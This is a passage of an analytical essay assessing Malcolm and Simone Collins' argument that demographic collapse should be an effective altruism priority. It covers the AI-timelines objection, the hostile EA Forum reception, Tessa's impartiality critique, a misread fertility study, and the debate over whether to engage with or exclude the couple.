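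The objection works like a discount. If transformative AI would remove the whole harm by arriving in time, then:

expected harm = harm without AI × chance that transformative AI doesn't come first

If that chance were 10%, a figure invented for illustration, both the expected harm and the good a donor can expect to do by preventing it would fall to a tenth.

The discount grows with the time a harm takes to arrive, and pronatalism's benefits come slowly. A child born in 2026 will probably start work in the 2040s. Suppose, again for illustration, that transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 22 years is then about 32%. At 10% a year, that chance drops to about 10%. For the great-grandchildren in the South Korean example, ninety years away, it is 1% at the lower rate and practically zero at the higher one. A bednet protects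 a child in the year someone hangs it up, so the discount barely affects it.

AI timelines have shortened since 2022. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes AI progress as much faster than most people anticipated. Anyone who found the objection persuasive when the Collinses published their post should find it considerably more persuasive in 2026. The objection also applies to MacAskill's worry about stagnation, since AI that can do research would make up for a shortage of human researchers.

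The Collinses replied in the comments on *Demographic Collapse* that people could dismiss almost any problem this way, from climate change to the risk of extinction from AI. But AI wouldn't have to be as powerful to ease a shortage of workers as to solve those problems. As one commenter answered, AI is more likely to reduce people's work than to solve climate change or make itself safe. The couple's own economics supports the commenter. They describe the economy as the number of workers times what each one produces, and say AI can replace a worker without copying a whole human.

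They could give better answers. A tenth of a very large harm is still large, and a cause with much less than a tenth of AI safety's funding might be neglected enough to make up for the discount. AI workers also wouldn't keep the Parsis from disappearing. If AI locks in the values of whoever is alive when it arrives, it matters a great deal who that is. But babies can't influence AI in the next few years, so this last argument favours working with people who can.

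Malcolm's own views on AI make his ranking hard to defend. If AI is dangerous, alignment comes first, as he accepted in 2022. If it is friendly and comes soon, it should ease the shortage of workers before today's babies grow up. The case for putting demographic collapse first is strongest if powerful AI is several decades away, but Malcolm wants companies to build it faster.

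## Why do some effective altruists want nothing to do with the Collinses?

The EA Forum's *Population decline* page lists the Collinses' 2022 post on demographic collapse at −31 points, with 27 comments. Points are roughly readers' votes for a post minus their votes against it. Disagreement about AI timelines doesn't explain such a poor reception.

Forum readers don't seem to mind the subject of population. An essay that assessed population growth as a priority got 119 points in November 2022. A retrospective on *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* got 96 points four months before the Collinses posted. That book is about the high birth rates of strict religious groups, which is very close to the Collinses' own worry.

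Some of the downvotes also came late. In November 2022, after Business Insider profiled the couple, a Forum user started a thread to warn people about them. Someone pointed to the old post there, and the thread's author later noted that readers had since heavily downvoted the post. So the score partly reflects what people thought of the Collinses, not just their argument.

### The impartiality objection

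A commenter called Tessa wrote the most influential criticism of the post. Tessa saw undercurrents of genetic determinism (the belief that genes settle what people become), homophobia, and ethnonationalism (putting one ethnic group's interests first). Tessa's underlying complaint was about impartiality, the principle that people matter equally however far away they live in space or time. Tessa doubted that anyone who wants the "right people" to have children, especially if that means wealthy Westerners, shares EA's idea of doing good.

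Tessa connected this to an older embarrassment for the movement, a 2013 thesis in which the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and have more productive workers. Tessa wanted effective altruists to reject that idea unequivocally.

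Beckstead's suggestion doesn't strictly violate impartiality. He was comparing how saving each person would affect everyone else, and someone who counts all lives equally can still care about those effects. The Collinses can defend themselves in the same way. They want effective altruists to have more children because they expect those children to treat outsiders well. But this defence fails if altruism doesn't run in families as strongly as they think, because they are then left with a preference for people like themselves.

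### How the Collinses replied

Simone Collins answered that traits can be heritable without being fixed. She said that she and Malcolm want a future that supports gay rights, and that they are trying to save cultures from extinction, not to pick the right parents.

The post partly supports Simone's reply. Its list of endangered groups includes Koreans, Japanese, Jains, Parsis and Emiratis, so Tessa's suspicion about wealthy Westerners doesn't fit well. The couple also wrote that a future in which their own descendants were the only surviving people close to EA would be far from ideal. Yet elsewhere they described any outlook that makes people receptive to low-birth-rate ideas, EA's included, as "essentially a terminal genetic condition", and they counted it as an advantage that most solutions led by effective altruists would enlarge EA. The Collinses want many cultures to survive, as Simone's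 reply says, but they also want more of a particular kind of person, which is what Tessa was objecting to.

The Collinses defended themselves better against the charge of homophobia. The post says that cultures which accept gay people have fewer children and that less tolerant neighbours eventually outnumber them. The Collinses presented this as a danger, and predicting an outcome doesn't mean wanting it. Another commenter thought readers were reacting to a "Devil's Premise", a factual claim one step away from an ugly conclusion. In this view, readers assume the writer accepts the conclusion and suspect dishonesty when the writer denies it.

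That explains some of the hostility, but the prediction is questionable. Another commenter argued that acceptance of gay people does little to lower birth rates, and that rising living standards and an increasingly cosmopolitan culture cause both greater acceptance and lower birth rates. Many same-sex couples now have children through adoption or IVF, which further weakens the link.

On ethnonationalism, Tessa quoted a phrase about EA being based in developed countries that an ageing population will hit hard. Malcolm Collins replied that this was simply where most of EA's money and activity were, which seems fair.

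The couple's remarks on immigration are harder to reconcile with impartiality. They had written that bringing in Africans specifically to support white people who don't work would be unethical. A commenter called this a terrible argument because it ignored people who move by choice and jumped to something like slavery. Simone replied that voluntary immigration had been beneficial and that she only opposed relying on it in ways that could lead to exploitation. Malcolm added that immigration works only while other countries stay poor, since birth rates fall as countries develop. He may be right in the long run, but people who choose to migrate usually expect to gain a great deal, and an impartial assessment would have to include that gain along with the benefit to the ageing country.

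### Malcolm's evidence on homophobia and genes

Malcolm supported the prediction about homophobia with a study. As he summarised it, conservatives' higher birth rates between 2004 and 2018 raised the number of Americans against same-sex marriage from 46.9 million to 54.8 million, an increase of 17%. *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values* (Vogl and Freese, 2020) reports that the share of adults opposed fell from 58% in 2004 to 25% in 2018, but most readers would take Malcolm's summary to mean that opposition grew.

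Both of Malcolm's figures are for 2018. The higher one is the actual number of opponents, and the lower one estimates how many there would have been if opposition were unrelated to family size. To get the estimate, Vogl and Freese took survey answers from adults over 25 and gave less weight to people from large families, so that each family counted once.

Suppose one family has a single child, who supports same-sex marriage, and another has four children, who all oppose it. Then 80% of the children are opposed, but the figure falls to 50% if each family is counted once. In the real data for 2018, the two figures were much closer, at roughly 25% and 21%.

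So high birth rates among religious conservatives did slow the change in attitudes to gay people, as the Collinses would expect, but people changing their minds had a much larger effect. Abortion is a better example for the couple, since opinion on it barely moved over the period. Vogl and Freese estimate that opposition to abortion was 3.6 percentage points higher than it would have been without the link to family size. If attitudes to gay people ever stopped changing, birth rates might start to matter more. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* makes a similar case for the whole world, on the grounds that people with egalitarian views of gender have fewer children and parents pass these views on. It also allows for other influences, such as economic development and education.

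The paper offers less support on genetics. Vogl and Freese say that natural selection can act on culture without any genetic inheritance, and they leave open how much genes influence these attitudes. Religion and education account for most of the link between the attitudes and family size. They also found no difference in fertility between people who identify as Republicans and those who don't, so the pattern doesn't extend to conservatism in general.

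Malcolm also used an analogy to defend predicting votes from genes. If each of 100,000 cards has a 60% chance of carrying a blue dot, the total number of dots is predictable even though no single card is certain to have one. The statistics are right, because if the cards are independent, the total would almost certainly be within 500 of 60,000.

But this works only if the 60% stays the same. If a change in the culture lowers every card's chance to 40%, the total drops to about 40,000 even though the cards are the same. Something like this happened with same-sex marriage. Opposition more than halved in 14 years, which is far too fast for genes to explain, since most of the adults at the end had also been adults at the start. Twin studies find that genes help explain why people in the same society differ in their politics, but we can't use them to predict what that society will believe in fifty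 years.

The Collinses admitted some of this uncertainty in the post, writing that who leaves a high-birth-rate family might depend more on chance than on inherited character. So Simone is strictly right that they aren't genetic determinists. But they still based a very confident forecast on inherited traits, and I think Tessa was reacting to that.

 

### The "faction" remark

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest sources of money until it went bankrupt in November 2022. On 12 November, Simone sent Business Insider a text message saying that she and Malcolm's "faction" was now "100X more likely to become a real, dominant faction" in EA. She described its members as more conservative, pronatalist, focused on building civilisation for the long term, and likely to fund themselves. Presumably she thought that people who didn't depend on Bankman-Fried's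 money would gain influence once it was gone. (The couple weren't entirely self-funding, given their grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.)

The user who started the warning thread thought the message was a sign that a power grab might be underway. They wanted nothing to do with a faction focused on genetic improvement and Western birth rates, and they asked whether MacAskill or the movement could publicly dissociate themselves from it. They worried that longtermist talk about protecting future generations would make such people's aims look respectable.

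In the comments, the user listed what a takeover might look like: money for research on birth rates, IVF and genetic engineering, a proposal to make population collapse a cause area, and arguments phrased in longtermist language. They conceded that none of this was easy to falsify. Sincere advocates would do the same things, and the Collinses had proposed their cause under their own names more than four months before FTX failed. The text message is better evidence because it is about who will dominate EA, not what is true. But it is a prediction, and a commenter pointed out months later that it hadn't come true.

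Another commenter thought the couple "just hilariously wrong about the odds" of winning over the movement. This person had children, wanted more, and thought it important for some people to work on the gap between how many children people want and how many they have, but objected to the Collinses' reasoning. The commenter thought a plan that needs every descendant to have eight children for eleven generations was about as realistic as planning to win the lottery every year, but allowed that the article might have paraphrased the couple unfairly.

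### Should EA debate them or keep them out?

A commenter named Chana worried that the thread would make pronatalist arguments politically unacceptable in EA whether or not they were correct. She would have preferred a post about where those arguments go wrong. The user replied that they did not want to debate the merits. They said that if a newly funded group of flat-earthers announced that it hoped to dominate EA, nobody would have to refute flat-earth theory before warning people about the group.

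Chana answered that the comparison takes for granted what the two sides disagree about. Everyone in EA agrees that the earth is round, but they don't agree about pronatalism, which covers everything from wanting more babies to wanting more babies of a certain kind. She admitted she had never worked out how to have a good conversation about whether something is too obviously wrong to discuss.

The user had a reasonable point too. A movement has limited time and a reputation to protect, and some ideas have a bad enough history that people can demand strong evidence before reopening them. The user also said that if longtermism led to the Collinses' kind of pronatalism, they would reject longtermism. That can be sound reasoning, since an unacceptable conclusion is evidence against the premises. But it only persuades people who already find the conclusion unacceptable, and persuading anyone else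 would require the debate the user wanted to avoid.

It would also be difficult to draw the boundary by topic, because a rule against discussing genes and birth rates would have applied to MacAskill, one of EA's leading figures. Someone in the thread quoted a passage from his *What We Owe the Future* about cloning scientists with Einstein's abilities to make up for a shrinking population. MacAskill added that the world's decision not to clone people may well be for the best, but a reader still said the passage would make them think twice about associating with him.

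Simone made her charge of "performative progressivism" in reply to someone who had raised the same text message under the couple's post. She wrote that the opportunity was for the whole community to refocus, which is much milder than the message itself, which was about her own side becoming dominant. Her reply also doesn't answer Tessa. Effective altruists buy bednets for children they will never meet because they count distant strangers equally, and this costs them money. The charge fits the refusal to debate somewhat better, although people can refuse for reasons other than wanting to look good.

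### Hearings on podcasts, and no reply to Hard EA

Some people close to EA were happy to talk to the couple. Spencer Greenberg interviewed them on *Clearer Thinking*, and his organisation had earlier collected the survey data behind their forecast about future Americans. They also appeared on The Bayesian Conspiracy, a podcast from the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with EA, in the episode *Demographic Collapse & Religion with Simone & Malcolm Collins*.

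Greenberg's interview led to the kind of discussion Chana had wanted. In June 2023, a Forum user called ben.smith posted *Is there a case for pronatalism as an effective cause area*, which says the couple make a fairly clear case that demographic collapse is coming, then asks whether their claims hold up and where the cause should rank. It got a modest but positive 17 points. A regular *Based Camp* listener wrote in the warning thread that they had become strongly pronatalist for a while, until concern for farmed animals made them doubt it. When someone pointed them to the couple's 2022 post, the listener said it contained views they wouldn't want people to associate with EA.

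No effective altruist appears to have published a reply to Hard EA by name between its launch and the end of 2026. The critics of 2022 were responding to a Forum post and a news article, before the project existed. The later silence isn't necessarily a boycott, since Collins and Collins promote Hard EA mainly to their own podcast audience, and outsiders have little to assess without a published record of grants.

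Tessa's objection would apply more strongly to Hard EA than it did to the post. In 2022, Simone could say that she and Malcolm wanted to preserve everybody's culture. Since then, in the episode on Amanda Askell, Malcolm has criticised caring equally about strangers and relatives. An effective altruist who believes in impartiality would therefore disagree with him about whose interests count, even before they compared causes.
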